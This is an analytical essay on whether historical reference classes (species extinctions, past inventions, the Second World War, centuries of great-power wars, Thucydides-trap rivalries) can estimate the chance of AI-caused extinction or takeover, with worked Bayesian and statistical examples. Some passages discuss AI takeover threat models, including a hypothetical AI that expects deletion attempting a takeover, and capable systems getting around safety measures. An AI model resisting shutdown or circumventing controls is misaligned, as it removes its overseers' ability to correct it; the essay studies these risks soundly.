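He then had to adjust for speed to base a forecast about AGI on human history. Humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage, and AGI might act much faster. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would move no faster than a biological species, which sets the human-based extinction rates to zero for the first fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that its speed would depend on how much computation it performed, which allows all the damage to happen within those fifty years.

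Past inventions raise a different difficulty. Humans have made many inventions that might reasonably have frightened people at the time, and none has caused extinction. To get a probability out of a row of zeros, Freitas-Groff begins with a standard assumption that puts the chance at one half before any evidence. After $n$ harmless inventions, this gives

$$P(\text{the next one causes extinction}) = \frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

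His fifty-year figure is 5 percent if he counts broad categories of threatening invention ($n = 9$), and 0.6 percent if he counts individual inventions ($n$ of about 81). Starting from another standard assumption, that every possible rate is equally likely, would raise the 5 percent to 9 percent. The fact that no invention has killed everyone is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to record it if one had.

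The method of averaging matters a great deal. Suppose two estimates have odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 10,000. Their ordinary average is a probability of about 25 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is 1 to 100, or about 1 percent. Freitas-Groff calculated both averages across his classes, using the same data and weights. The ordinary average gave a 3.75 percent chance of extinction within fifty years, and the geometric one gave 0.03 percent.

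Depending on these choices, his estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and encourages people to adjust the results. But he concludes from them that the risk is large enough to take seriously and that most reference classes don't make extinction more likely than not.

The first conclusion is sound if one accepts the range, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The second is less well supported. Only the megafauna class had an extinction rate above one half, and he suspects that humans were a special case. He also recognizes that humans were special because they were the most intelligent species, and superior intelligence is what people fear about AGI. Whether to average humans with gorillas or treat them as the best precedent depends on how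 intelligence works, which can't be determined by counting past cases.

### What control of resources means

Freitas-Groff's range for the share of humanity's resources under AGI control is 5 to 60 percent, and he was surprised that it exceeded the range for extinction by so much. Part of the reason is that "control" can mean many things. A state, for example, controls its citizens in a very different sense than a company controls its factories. His measures for governments and corporations include US government spending (44 percent of the economy), corporate assets (54 percent of the world total in one estimate), government jobs (18 percent of employment in a group of mostly rich countries) and citizenship of some state (99.9 percent of people).

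When a reader asked Freitas-Groff about the range, he explained that it estimates how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. None of these figures, including the 60 percent at the top of the range, is the chance that AI seizes control against people's will. Freitas-Groff says that what he calls takeover could in theory improve human prospects, and that humans could keep their autonomy if they decided what AI systems did. His own loose guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future.

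### The missing class of conquests

The document has no class of wars or conquests in which one agent chose whether to attack another. War appears only in the list of known extinction threats, alongside supernovas and supervolcanoes, where Freitas-Groff considers how likely a nuclear war or a biological attack would be to kill everyone.

A reader suggested a class that comes closer, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. They competed with our ancestors for much of the same food and territory, as AIs and humans might compete for energy and land. Freitas-Groff had already considered this class, and thought that of about 18 species in the human genus, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. The others seem to have died out for other reasons, such as changes in climate, or to have merged with the larger population. One in 18 is about 6 percent,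 close to his average for species in general, but he thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

He also considered the fate of indigenous peoples, using a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear. He left this out because much of the language loss reflects absorption into larger societies rather than extinction. That is a good reason to exclude it from the extinction estimates but not from the estimates of control, because a people can survive and still lose its land, its government and its say over the future. To use such cases properly, he would also have needed to count the peoples whom a stronger neighbor could have absorbed but didn't.

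## How much the Second World War can establish on its own

Freitas-Groff's six classes leave out wars of conquest, and anyone who wanted to add them would probably start with the Second World War. Every great power of the time fought in it. Historians also know unusually well how its leaders reached their decisions, because the Allies captured the German government's archives and questioned many of its surviving officials, but all of this evidence comes from one war.

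### The war in arguments about AI

Miller draws several precedents from the war. Miller cites Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, both in 1941, to argue that leaders sometimes go ahead with projects they expect to end badly. The Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed through the Ardennes in 1940, is Miller's analogy for safety measures that a capable system gets around. Nazi propaganda illustrates how control of information can change what a population values. Miller also holds that a future under a misaligned system could be at least as bad as the concentration camps, where prisoners were worked to death.

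The part of the catalogue about takeover omits the war, although Germany and Japan overran most of Europe and a large part of Asia. Both had lost these conquests by September 1945, so they are awkward examples of a stronger party dictating the future. Other writers use the war differently. Goldstein, for instance, asks whether what kept its armies from using poison gas on one another would also restrain AIs.

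None of these uses of the war shows how often powerful agents attack. Pearl Harbor and the invasion of the Soviet Union are parallels for the people who build AI, the Maginot Line bears on whether an attacker can win, and the camps bear on how victors treat the defeated. One case is enough for Miller's point about the camps, because the worst possible outcome must be at least as bad as the worst that has happened. But it doesn't show whether a misaligned AI would run anything similar. Germany was short of workers, and by 1944 it held more than seven million foreign laborers, most of them by force. An AI system that could do the work more cheaply with machines would lack that motive, though it would also have no need to keep anyone alive as a worker.

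### One attack in one trial

If we treat the whole war as one trial, in which a powerful agent could have attacked or held back and did attack, how much should this raise an estimate of how often such agents attack?

Statisticians usually answer with a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown rate by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. They work like counts of imaginary earlier cases, $a$ attacks and $b$ cases of restraint. The starting estimate is $a/(a+b)$. After $s$ attacks in $n$ real trials, it becomes

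$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

The table applies this to three people who start with different priors.

| Prior | Estimate before | After one attack | After one case of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Very high and very low rates more likely ($a=0.5$, $b=0.5$) | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Attacks fairly rare ($a=2$, $b=8$) | 20% | 27% | 18% |

The first two priors are the standard assumptions that Freitas-Groff used for past inventions. Both give an initial estimate of 50 percent, but the second person suspects that powerful agents either almost always attack or almost never do, so a single attack raises that person's estimate more. The third person reasons like someone who has already seen ten cases, two of them attacks, so an eleventh case changes the estimate little.

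If $m$ is the starting estimate, one attack raises it by

$$\frac{1-m}{a+b+1}$$

For the third person that is 0.8 divided by 11, or about 7 percentage points. The three people have seen the same war, and their estimates range from 27 to 75 percent only because their prior beliefs differed. With 60 attacks in 100 independent trials, their estimates would be 60, 60 and 56 percent, and the priors would hardly matter.

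Studying more wars would not settle every question, however. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, study the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. They prove that no method can estimate this chance to within a given percentage for every possible distribution, so a forecaster has to assume something about the distribution's shape. A takeover by an artificial agent would be a new kind of event in the record of wars. The result holds even when the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which people who reject the membership premise would deny is true here.

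### Seven great powers are not seven trials

Treating each great power as a separate trial would seem to get more data out of the war. By the usual count there were seven great powers in 1939, and by the end of 1941 four of them (Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union) had invaded other countries to gain territory. Four attacks in seven trials would raise the third person's estimate from 20 to 35 percent.

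The calculation assumes that each government decided independently, but Germany's decisions shaped all the others. In Stanford News' *Axis powers miscalculated after early advantages in World War II*, the military historian Victor Davis Hanson explains that the German-Soviet pact of August 1939 freed Hitler to concentrate on the west. A secret part of the pact also left Stalin free to act in eastern Poland and much of the Baltic region. Italy entered the war once France was clearly losing. According to Hanson, the Japanese reasoned that if the United States had stood by while Britain was bombed in 1940, it would not fight to rescue European colonies in Asia.

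There is a standard correction for cases that move together. If the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With seven countries and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 7 divided by 4, or 1.75 trials. Shrinking the four attacks and three abstentions in proportion leaves one attack and three-quarters of an abstention, and the third person's estimate rises to only 26 percent. Nobody knows the true correlation, and 0.5 is just for illustration. If it were 1, the seven countries would count as one trial.

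The count also depends on what X means. Britain invaded neutral Iceland in May 1940 to keep Germany from getting there first, and in August 1941 it invaded Iran together with the Soviet Union. It annexed neither country. If X means "invade a country that has not attacked you", Britain counts too, and the total is five out of seven.

### What a single case can do

One case can refute a claim that something never happens. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a large trade agreement in February 1940, and Soviet trains were still delivering grain and oil when Germany invaded on June 22, 1941. The invasion refutes the claim that a powerful agent would never attack a partner that supplies it, but not Barnett's claim that such agents usually prefer trade, which allows for exceptions.

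A well-documented case can also reveal a mechanism. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The navy had enough in reserve for perhaps two years. Each month of peace left the navy weaker, so leaders who doubted that they could win a long war still had a reason to start a war soon. If, for example, they valued victory at 100, defeat at 0 and peace on American terms at 10, war was the better bet as long as their chance of winning was above 10 percent.

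Miller is therefore right that Japan's leaders knowingly took a terrible risk, but they need not have been irrational. The same reasoning could apply to an artificial agent that had nothing else in common with Japan. A system that expected its developers to delete it next month might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, because it had little to lose. A low chance of success is thus much less protection against an agent that is unhappy with its situation than against one that is content.

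Details within a single case can also favor one explanation over another. Miller uses the German invasion of the Soviet Union to make the same point he makes with Pearl Harbor, noting that German officers understood the danger of fighting on two fronts. Hanson thinks the Axis leaders had convinced themselves that they could wage a global war. The German army invaded without winter clothing for most of its soldiers because its planners expected to win before the cold came, which fits Hanson's explanation better. Such a shortage might have an 80 percent chance of occurring if the planners were overconfident, but only a 20 percent chance if they expected a long and doubtful campaign. The ratio is 4 to 1, so someone who began by considering the two explanations equally likely should now give overconfidence an 80 percent chance. The two percentages are guesses, but it's hard to think of plausible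 ones that would reverse the result.

Organizations face the same difficulty when they try to learn from very rare accidents. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how they can experience such events more richly and simulate more experience. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) applies the first method to aviation. It recommends treating an incident as a detailed story instead of one data point, comparing how people with different expertise interpret it, and breaking it into many smaller events.

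A war offers thousands of such smaller events, including the decision about winter clothing. They can greatly improve our understanding of why Germany attacked. They help far less in estimating how often powerful agents attack, because they all come from the same war and are no more independent of one another than the seven great powers were. March and colleagues also explain that people may treat an event as critical because it changed the course of history, changed what people believed, or became a powerful metaphor. All three are true of the Second World War, but they don't make it a typical war.

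Military historians have tried the second approach with computers. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Bookshelf 25-1* (2025) reviews a book in which Fagan and colleagues use approximate Bayesian computation to rerun single military engagements, in some cases millions of times. The program tries many settings, keeps those that roughly reproduce what happened, and uses them to simulate what else could have happened. This is a good way to find out whether the winner of a battle was lucky. It is much less useful for studying the decision to go to war, because the programmer would have to write a rule for when leaders attack, and that rule would determine how often they attacked.

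### Cases chosen because war broke out

People study the Second World War because it happened, and political scientists have long warned against choosing cases by their outcome. Lustick, who works on simulating rare political events, reviews proposals for getting more observations of them, including two from King and Zeng (2001). One of the two is to collect every war but only a random sample of the much more common cases of peace.

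In a hypothetical set of 2,000 serious disputes, 20 led to war. A scholar who studies only the wars finds that a rapid shift in power preceded 16 of them. That finding would not link shifts to war if shifts were equally common in disputes that ended peacefully, so the scholar draws 20 of the peaceful disputes at random and finds a shift in 4. In this sample, rapid shifts were four times as common in the disputes that led to war as in the peaceful ones. Because the scholar made half the sample wars, it can't be used on its own to estimate how often disputes lead to war. But the scholar knows that the overall rate was 1 percent, and can use it to estimate that about 4 percent of disputes with a rapid shift ended in war.

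The Second World War is just one of the 20 wars, and it gives us no examples of disputes that stayed peaceful. Japan's oil shortage can show how a shift in power leads to war, but to know how often it does, we would also need to look at states that kept the peace while running out of something vital.

### What the main powers did with their power

The war gives even less guidance on how victors behave, because its main powers behaved differently. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, invaded Poland on September 1, 1939, and by the summer of 1941 controlled most of the continent west of the Soviet Union. It murdered about six million Jews and killed or starved about three million Soviet prisoners of war, along with millions of other people. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale invasion of China in July 1937. That winter its soldiers massacred civilians and prisoners in Nanjing,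 and many estimates of the dead exceed 200,000. After Pearl Harbor, Japan took Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies within about six months.

The Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland on September 17, 1939, and shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners the following spring. In 1940 it also took territory from Finland and Romania and annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It lost these lands to Germany and its allies in 1941, recovered most of them by 1945 and then kept them. The Baltic states regained their independence only in 1991.

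The Western Allies fought ruthlessly too. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. But the United States, Britain and France then helped rebuild the countries they had beaten. West Germany had its own government by 1949 and received about $1.4 billion from the Marshall Plan, the American program of aid to Europe. Japan adopted a democratic constitution in 1947 and regained its sovereignty in 1952, although the United States kept Okinawa until 1972.

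Someone who expects the worst from a victorious AI can cite Germany's conduct as an occupier, and someone more hopeful can cite the American occupation of Japan. Averaging the two cases would be pointless because we need to explain why they differ. Political values were part of the reason, but the United States also came to need its former enemies. Its first occupation orders for Germany, in 1945, generally forbade steps to rebuild the economy, and it replaced them in 1947 as its rivalry with the Soviet Union grew. If that need was a major reason for the rebuilding, the American example gives little reassurance about an AI system that needed nothing from the humans it had defeated.

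Knowing which power won also isn't enough to predict how it will treat weaker countries. The Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, but it left Finland independent after taking about a tenth of its land, and it withdrew its troops from eastern Austria in 1955. The Finns had shown in two wars that conquering them would mean heavy losses, and the Austrians had promised to stay neutral.

### Forecasting Hitler from earlier tyrants

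The war is now a source of precedents, but people at the time looked to earlier history for precedents that would help them understand Hitler. *Who Was “Hitler” Before Hitler?* (Rosenfeld, 2018) collects their comparisons, mostly from English-language newspapers of the 1930s and 1940s. The writers did not yet know how things would turn out, so their comparisons can be used to test forecasts based on precedent. The table gives some of the clearest comparisons.

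| Compared with | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Georges Boulanger, a French general who hesitated to seize power in the 1880s and lost his following | The Nazi party will decline at future elections (October 1932) | Its vote fell in November, but Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 |
| Maximilien Robespierre, who sent many to the guillotine and then died on it | Hitler may soon meet the same fate (July 1934) | He ruled for almost eleven more years |
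| Napoleon III, who promised peace when he became emperor of France | Hitler may start foreign wars, as Napoleon III did (July 1934) | He did |
| Charles V, a Holy Roman emperor who retired to a monastery | Hitler might hand over power to Hermann Göring (1939) | He held power until his suicide in 1945 |
| Napoleon, who threatened to invade Britain and lost at Waterloo nine years later | Hitler will fall in less than nine years (1940) | He fell in five |

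Three of the five came true, but the fall in the Nazi vote did not keep Hitler from power, and five picked examples can't give a success rate. Writers were also free to choose which tyrant to compare with Hitler. Rosenfeld found others who took comfort from Napoleon III, because a military defeat had ended his reign. In 1940, some of Hitler's opponents used Napoleon to calm the British public, while others used him to argue that Hitler was worse.

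Many of the comparisons were reassuring because every earlier tyrant had died or fallen, so it was safe to predict that Hitler would fall too. People needed to know how much harm he would do first. Jewish newspapers in 1933 compared him to Pharaoh and to Haman, the biblical official who plotted to kill the Jews of Persia, and predicted that the Jewish people would outlive him. They did, but those stories prepared no one for the murder of six million people. After the pogrom of November 1938, the *Wisconsin Jewish Chronicle* called such comparisons meaningless. The playwright Ernst Toller had already written in October 1930 that "analogies no longer function".

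These observers compared a European politician with other human rulers, several of them fairly recent. Those rulers had much more in common with him than a state has with an AI system, and the observers still misjudged the scale of what was coming. A wrong comparison can also affect who gains power. The historian E. H. Carr noted that many Bolshevik leaders rejected Trotsky as Lenin's successor because Trotsky seemed more like Napoleon than Stalin did.

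### The Munich analogy

After 1945, Hitler became the standard comparison. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France had agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, and within six months Germany had occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Clarke (2024), in *Comparing today’s world to the 1930s is lazy and dangerous*, writes that many American policymakers concluded from this that concessions to an aggressor at best delay war and make the aggressor stronger when it comes. Hanson defends a version of this lesson, arguing that appeasement convinced Hitler that the Western countries were too traumatized by the First World War to fight.

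This is persuasive as an account of Hitler, but governments have also used it to predict what other leaders would do. In July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal, which was mostly owned by British and French shareholders. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, saw Nasser as a new Mussolini who would dominate the region unless he was stopped, and the French prime minister compared Nasser's writings to *Mein Kampf*. Even the leader of the British opposition, who later opposed the use of force, likened the seizure to the behavior of Hitler and Mussolini.

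Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn, in collusion with Israel. The United States refused to support the falling pound, and Britain and France had to withdraw by the end of the year. Nasser kept the canal, which gave the forecast a fair test. Egypt reopened it in 1957 and compensated the shareholders. Nasser later sent troops into a civil war in Yemen and remained hostile to Israel, but Egypt did not go on to conquer the Middle East.

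March and colleagues call learning reliable when people come to share an interpretation, and valid when the interpretation helps them predict events. The lesson of Munich was very reliable in 1956, since politicians who disagreed about nearly everything else shared it. Their agreement probably made it harder to notice that the lesson didn't fit.

The best evidence that such comparisons influence decisions comes from Vietnam. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to judge what is at stake, which options might succeed and what could go wrong, as well as to justify policies they chose for other reasons. Khong interviewed senior officials and read declassified documents on the American decisions of 1965, and found that three analogies could account for the choices. Munich suggested that abandoning South Vietnam would invite further aggression. The Korean War suggested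 that the United States could save the southern half of a divided country, but should escalate gradually to avoid bringing in China. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the Americans would lose too.

Officials gave the warning about Dien Bien Phu less weight than the other two, though it proved the best forecast. North Vietnam won in 1975. Communists also took Laos and Cambodia that year, as someone reasoning from Munich might have expected, but Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not follow. By early 1979, Vietnam had invaded Cambodia and China had attacked Vietnam, though all three were communist. Defenders of the war could reply that ten years of fighting had given the other countries time to grow stronger, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the escalation of 1965.

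Suez and Vietnam are also famous because they went badly, so they can't show that the Munich analogy usually misleads. President Truman had the 1930s in mind when he sent troops to defend South Korea in 1950, and South Korea survived. Clarke thinks the analogy leads people to skip asking what a particular rival wants, and this objection doesn't depend on how often the analogy has failed. Writers who compare China, Russia and Iran to the Axis, for example, describe them as countries shut out of the international order, though China has the world's second-largest economy and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

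A small calculation shows what the analogy takes for granted. Suppose a rival demands something worth 10. Refusing leads to a war now, which costs 60. Conceding satisfies a rival with limited aims, but a rival with unlimited aims will use the gain to fight a worse war later, which costs 100. If $h$ is the chance that its aims are unlimited, conceding is better when

$$10 + 100h < 60, \quad \text{or} \quad h < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

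For Hitler, $h$ was close to 1. Someone who reasons from Munich assumes the same value for the next rival, although that value is what is in dispute. People who cited Munich against Barnett's proposal to give AI agents legal freedoms would be making the same assumption about those agents. Miller could argue that $h$ is high for almost any capable AI system because, under instrumental convergence, the system could use whatever it gained to pursue its goals. That argument might be right, but it depends on a claim about artificial agents, for which Hitler's behavior in 1939 provides almost no evidence.

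## Whether five centuries of great-power war yield a stable rate

Scholars have counted the great-power wars of the past five centuries, so there is more than one war to learn from. But the larger sample helps only if wars have come at a fairly steady rate. If the rate kept changing, the average may not describe any particular period, including the next one.

### Two lists of wars

*Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, by the political scientist Jack Levy (1994), defines a great power as a state that is militarily strong compared with others, can use force beyond its own borders, and is regarded as a great power by other states. Levy's list of wars includes only those that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle. Joshua Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints the full version of the list, which runs from 1495 to 1975. (Joshua Goldstein studies long cycles of war and is not the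 philosopher Simon Goldstein.) Great powers fought in 119 wars during those years, 64 of which had great powers on both sides.

Levy's set of great powers changes over time. Spain drops out in 1808, Japan joins in 1905 and China joins in 1949. The Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, isn't one of his 64 great-power wars because he counts Japan only from the following year. The Korean War is one of them because China had joined the year before it began. It is the only one that began after 1945, so a scholar who thought China too weak to count in 1950 would find no great-power wars in that period.

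The Correlates of War project covers a shorter period but includes every state. According to *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, it defines an interstate war as sustained battles, with at least 1,000 battle deaths, between the armed forces of two or more states. There were 95 such wars between 1823 and 2003. The project also lists militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force that never led to war.

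### How the starting year changes the rate

Levy's 64 wars in 481 years come to 1.3 per decade. The 30 years from 1946 to 1975 had one, or 0.3 per decade. No two great powers have fought a war of that size since, so the table extends the count to the end of 2025. The last column gives the chance of at least one war in a decade, which is $1 - e^{-r}$ if wars begin at random at a constant rate of $r$ per decade.

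| Counting from | Great-power wars begun | Wars per decade | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495 | 64 | 1.21 | 70% |
| 1600 | 37 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 1700 | 20 | 0.61 | 46% |
| 1816 | 9 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 1939 | 3 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 1946 | 1 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1954 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

We would expect a great-power war in most decades if we counted from 1495, but only about one every eight decades if we counted from 1946. Starting the count in 1946 instead of 1939 cuts the rate by almost two-thirds.

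Chance alone is a poor explanation for this pattern. Of the 64 wars, 27 began before 1600, 17 in the seventeenth century, 10 in the eighteenth, 5 in the nineteenth and 5 between 1900 and 1975. If the rate had been constant and the wars independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. Counting the Thirty Years' War as one war, rather than four as Levy does, lowers the total only to 61.

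Wars between great powers fell from 1.7 per decade before 1816 to 0.6 from 1816 to 1975, but Levy's data show no sign of a decline in wars with a great power on one side only. The other 55 wars on the list were of this kind, and they began at a rate of 1.1 per decade in the first period and 1.3 in the second. The list leaves out colonial conquests such as Britain's in India, so the true rate of attacks on weaker peoples was higher. An artificial agent far stronger than its human opponents would resemble a great power facing a weaker state more than one of two equals, so these wars are a closer comparison than wars between great powers.

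Wars between great powers also became deadlier as they became rarer. Joshua Goldstein finds that they killed about 10,000 people a year in the sixteenth century, about 100,000 a year at their peaks in the next two centuries, and about two million a year in the world wars. Great-power war therefore appears to have declined over the long run when measured by the number of wars, but to have increased, at least until 1945, when measured by deaths.

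### Why a few wars dominate the average

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total. The great powers lost about 32 million soldiers in Levy's 64 wars, 40 percent of them in the Second World War and 24 percent in the First. The average war killed about 500,000 of their soldiers, but half of the wars killed fewer than about 36,000. Without the two world wars, the average falls to about 185,000.

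The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, asks readers to imagine that Americans' heights followed a pattern similar to the severity of wars, with the same average height as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass many tiny people and might conclude that nobody was tall, before meeting a giant who changed the average.

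Clauset finds that the larger wars in the Correlates of War data, those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, fit a power law. In a power law, the chance that a war kills at least $x$ people falls in a regular way as $x$ grows:

$$P(\text{deaths} \ge x) \propto x^{-0.53}$$

Since $10^{-0.53}$ is about 0.3, wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30 percent as common, which is a slow decline. With an exponent this small, the average death toll never stabilizes however many wars we observe, because a war large enough to shift it will eventually occur. Long quiet periods are also normal, so a few decades without a huge war are weak evidence about the risk of one.

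Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimate how much the observed average death toll understates the true one. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, soldiers and civilians, and scaled the deaths to today's population. A simple fit gives an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. So they transformed the death tolls so that the upper limit, the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015, became infinite, fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back.

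For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people by this measure, the recorded average is about 18 million deaths, and their estimate of the true average is about 37 million. The gap represents wars that are possible but so rare that none has happened yet. The estimate changed little when they removed events at random, which matters because the records are poor. For example, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people or a tenth as many. No conflict in their data killed more than 19 percent of humanity, so the curve beyond that point is an extrapolation.

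### The dispute over the long peace

Scholars call the period since 1945 the long peace because no war has come close to the Second World War in size. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this peace reflects a real decline in violence. According to Cunen and Hjort's summary in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), part of his argument is that people once saw war as natural and sometimes even good, but came to see it as evil in the twentieth century.

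Pinker prefers to measure deaths relative to the world's population. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) explains that this approximates the chance that a person alive at the time would die in a given conflict. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if wars haven't changed. The measure also implies that a war in Yemen would become less deadly if Canada's population doubled. Pinker's measure is reasonable for estimating how dangerous it is to be alive, but absolute numbers are a better guide to how powerful agents behave, because population growth elsewhere doesn't make a state less violent.

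In work first published in 2018, Clauset tested whether the long peace departs from the earlier pattern. He simulated many histories by keeping the actual starting year of each of the 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from all 95, so the distribution of war sizes stayed the same over time. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

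In 62 percent of the simulated histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. Clauset concluded that the long peace could easily be luck. The recent pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from a steady risk of war. He also estimated a 43 percent chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any century.

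The 62 percent comes from a fairly lenient test, though, because a quiet stretch anywhere in the record counts. If we had chosen 1940 as the dividing line in advance and scattered the 24 large wars at random over the 181 years, five or fewer would land in the last 64 years about 10 percent of the time. That is too often to rule out luck, but it makes a real change look more plausible. However, nobody chose 1940 in advance, and a period that begins just after the start of the deadliest war on record is bound to look peaceful by comparison.

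The political scientist Bear Braumoeller wrote the most detailed reply to Pinker, in *Only the Dead*. Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars, wars that engulf the international system, per century over the last five hundred years. This is a 2 percent chance in any year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is

$$0.98^{70} \approx 0.24$$

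so a peace that long would be unsurprising. Braumoeller thought the world would need about 150 years of peace to establish a trend, which is roughly when the figure drops below 5 percent.

But Braumoeller's other findings also count against a stable rate. According to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts, excluding the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller told the Modern War Institute that there is no long-term decline in war by any measure. That may be right, but a rate with no long-term decline can still vary fourfold. A forecaster who used the average for the whole period would have been badly wrong for much of it.

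*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) applied a more flexible model to the same 95 wars and found that the distribution of battle deaths changed over time. Its best estimate for the date of the change is 1950, but 1939 and 1965 are also likely. Nygård told Science Norway that wars since Korea have killed a quarter as many people as wars before it.

In a paper written in 2020 and posted in 2026, Cunen and Hjort try to narrow down the date by adding a second source of evidence, how often the word "anti-war" appears in millions of digitized books. The combined estimate is 1965. This is a way to test the claim about attitudes, but it assumes that the vocabulary of books and the deadliness of wars changed for the same reason and at the same time. Cunen and Hjort acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

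The newest test, by Jacobs and Chen (2026) in *Pi-Change*, finds breaks in the record of combat deaths at 1913 and 1946, which they think supports the long peace. Their program divides the record into periods and applies a penalty for each break. The penalty is lower near dates that the user considers likely, and Jacobs and Chen chose 1914 and 1939. Without those dates, the program found several additional breaks. The result is not independent evidence that the world wars were turning points, because the lower penalty made the program more likely to find breaks near them.

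Clauset's test and the later ones conflict less than they seem to. Clauset accepts that a moderate change could have gone undetected, and rules out only a dramatic one. Cirillo and Taleb likewise write that the data are neither for nor against a structural change. They put the average gap between conflicts with at least five million deaths at 93 years, and if such conflicts occur at random, about half of all sixty-year periods would have none. They found no trend, but wars this large are too rare to reveal one, so their closing remark that humanity has been "as violent as usual" is stronger than the evidence supports.

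### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

Some scholars count only the cases that most resemble the one they care about, rather than using long lists of wars. The political scientist Graham Allison does this with the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes sixteen such rivalries since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. Allison was concerned with China and the United States, but someone could easily use the same figure in an argument about AI, with artificial agents as the rising power and humans as the ruling one.

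The first case ended peacefully. Spain's voyages to the Americas threatened Portugal's lead in exploration, and the two came close to war. The pope drew a line dividing the new lands between them, Portugal rejected it, and in 1494 the two kingdoms agreed on one farther west. The Belfer Center thinks the threat of excommunication did much to keep the peace, because both monarchies depended on the church for legitimacy. No obvious institution has comparable power over both humans and AI systems.

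Twelve out of sixteen is 75 percent, but sixteen cases leave a lot of room for luck. If the true chance of war were one half, twelve or more wars would occur with probability

$$\frac{1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1}{2^{16}} \approx 0.038$$

where the numerator counts the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 wars. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 48 to 93 percent. The three people whose different priors kept them far apart after the Second World War would now give estimates of 72, 74 and 54 percent. The larger sample has brought them much closer together, provided that the cases are independent and fairly chosen.

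Allison's cases are probably neither independent of each other nor consistently chosen. The Hapsburgs are one of the two sides in three of the first four cases. Portugal was never a great power on Levy's list, so the first case would not qualify under Levy's rules. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, points out that Allison never says how fast a power must rise, or by what measure. Allison's list includes Germany's growing influence over Britain and France since the 1990s, although all three were allies, but omits the American takeover of French and British positions in Asia and Africa after 1945.

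Allison's project was also considering 14 cases, only seven of which ended in war. Graduate students and faculty at NYU made their own list of 21, then excluded rivalries driven mainly by religion or dynasty, which they thought irrelevant to the United States and China. The table shows how these choices change the rate.

| Cases counted | Wars | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 of 16 | 75% | 48–93% |
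| Allison's list without religious and dynastic rivalries | 10 of 14 | 71% | 42–92% |
| NYU's list with the same kind of exclusion | 12 of 18 | 67% | 41–87% |
| Allison's list plus the fourteen further cases | 19 of 30 | 63% | 44–80% |
| Only cases since 1950 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.4–58% |

The first four rates are close together, so recoding the older cases makes little difference, but the rate changes greatly with the date. In the longer list of thirty cases, 18 of the 23 before 1950 ended in war, compared with 1 of the 7 since then. If the date were irrelevant, the chance of so few wars among the recent cases would be less than 1 in 200. Hanania suggests several reasons for the change, including nuclear weapons, greater wealth and satellites that make it easier to judge a rival's strength. Some of these might not apply to a conflict with AI, since satellites can't measure an AI system's abilities.

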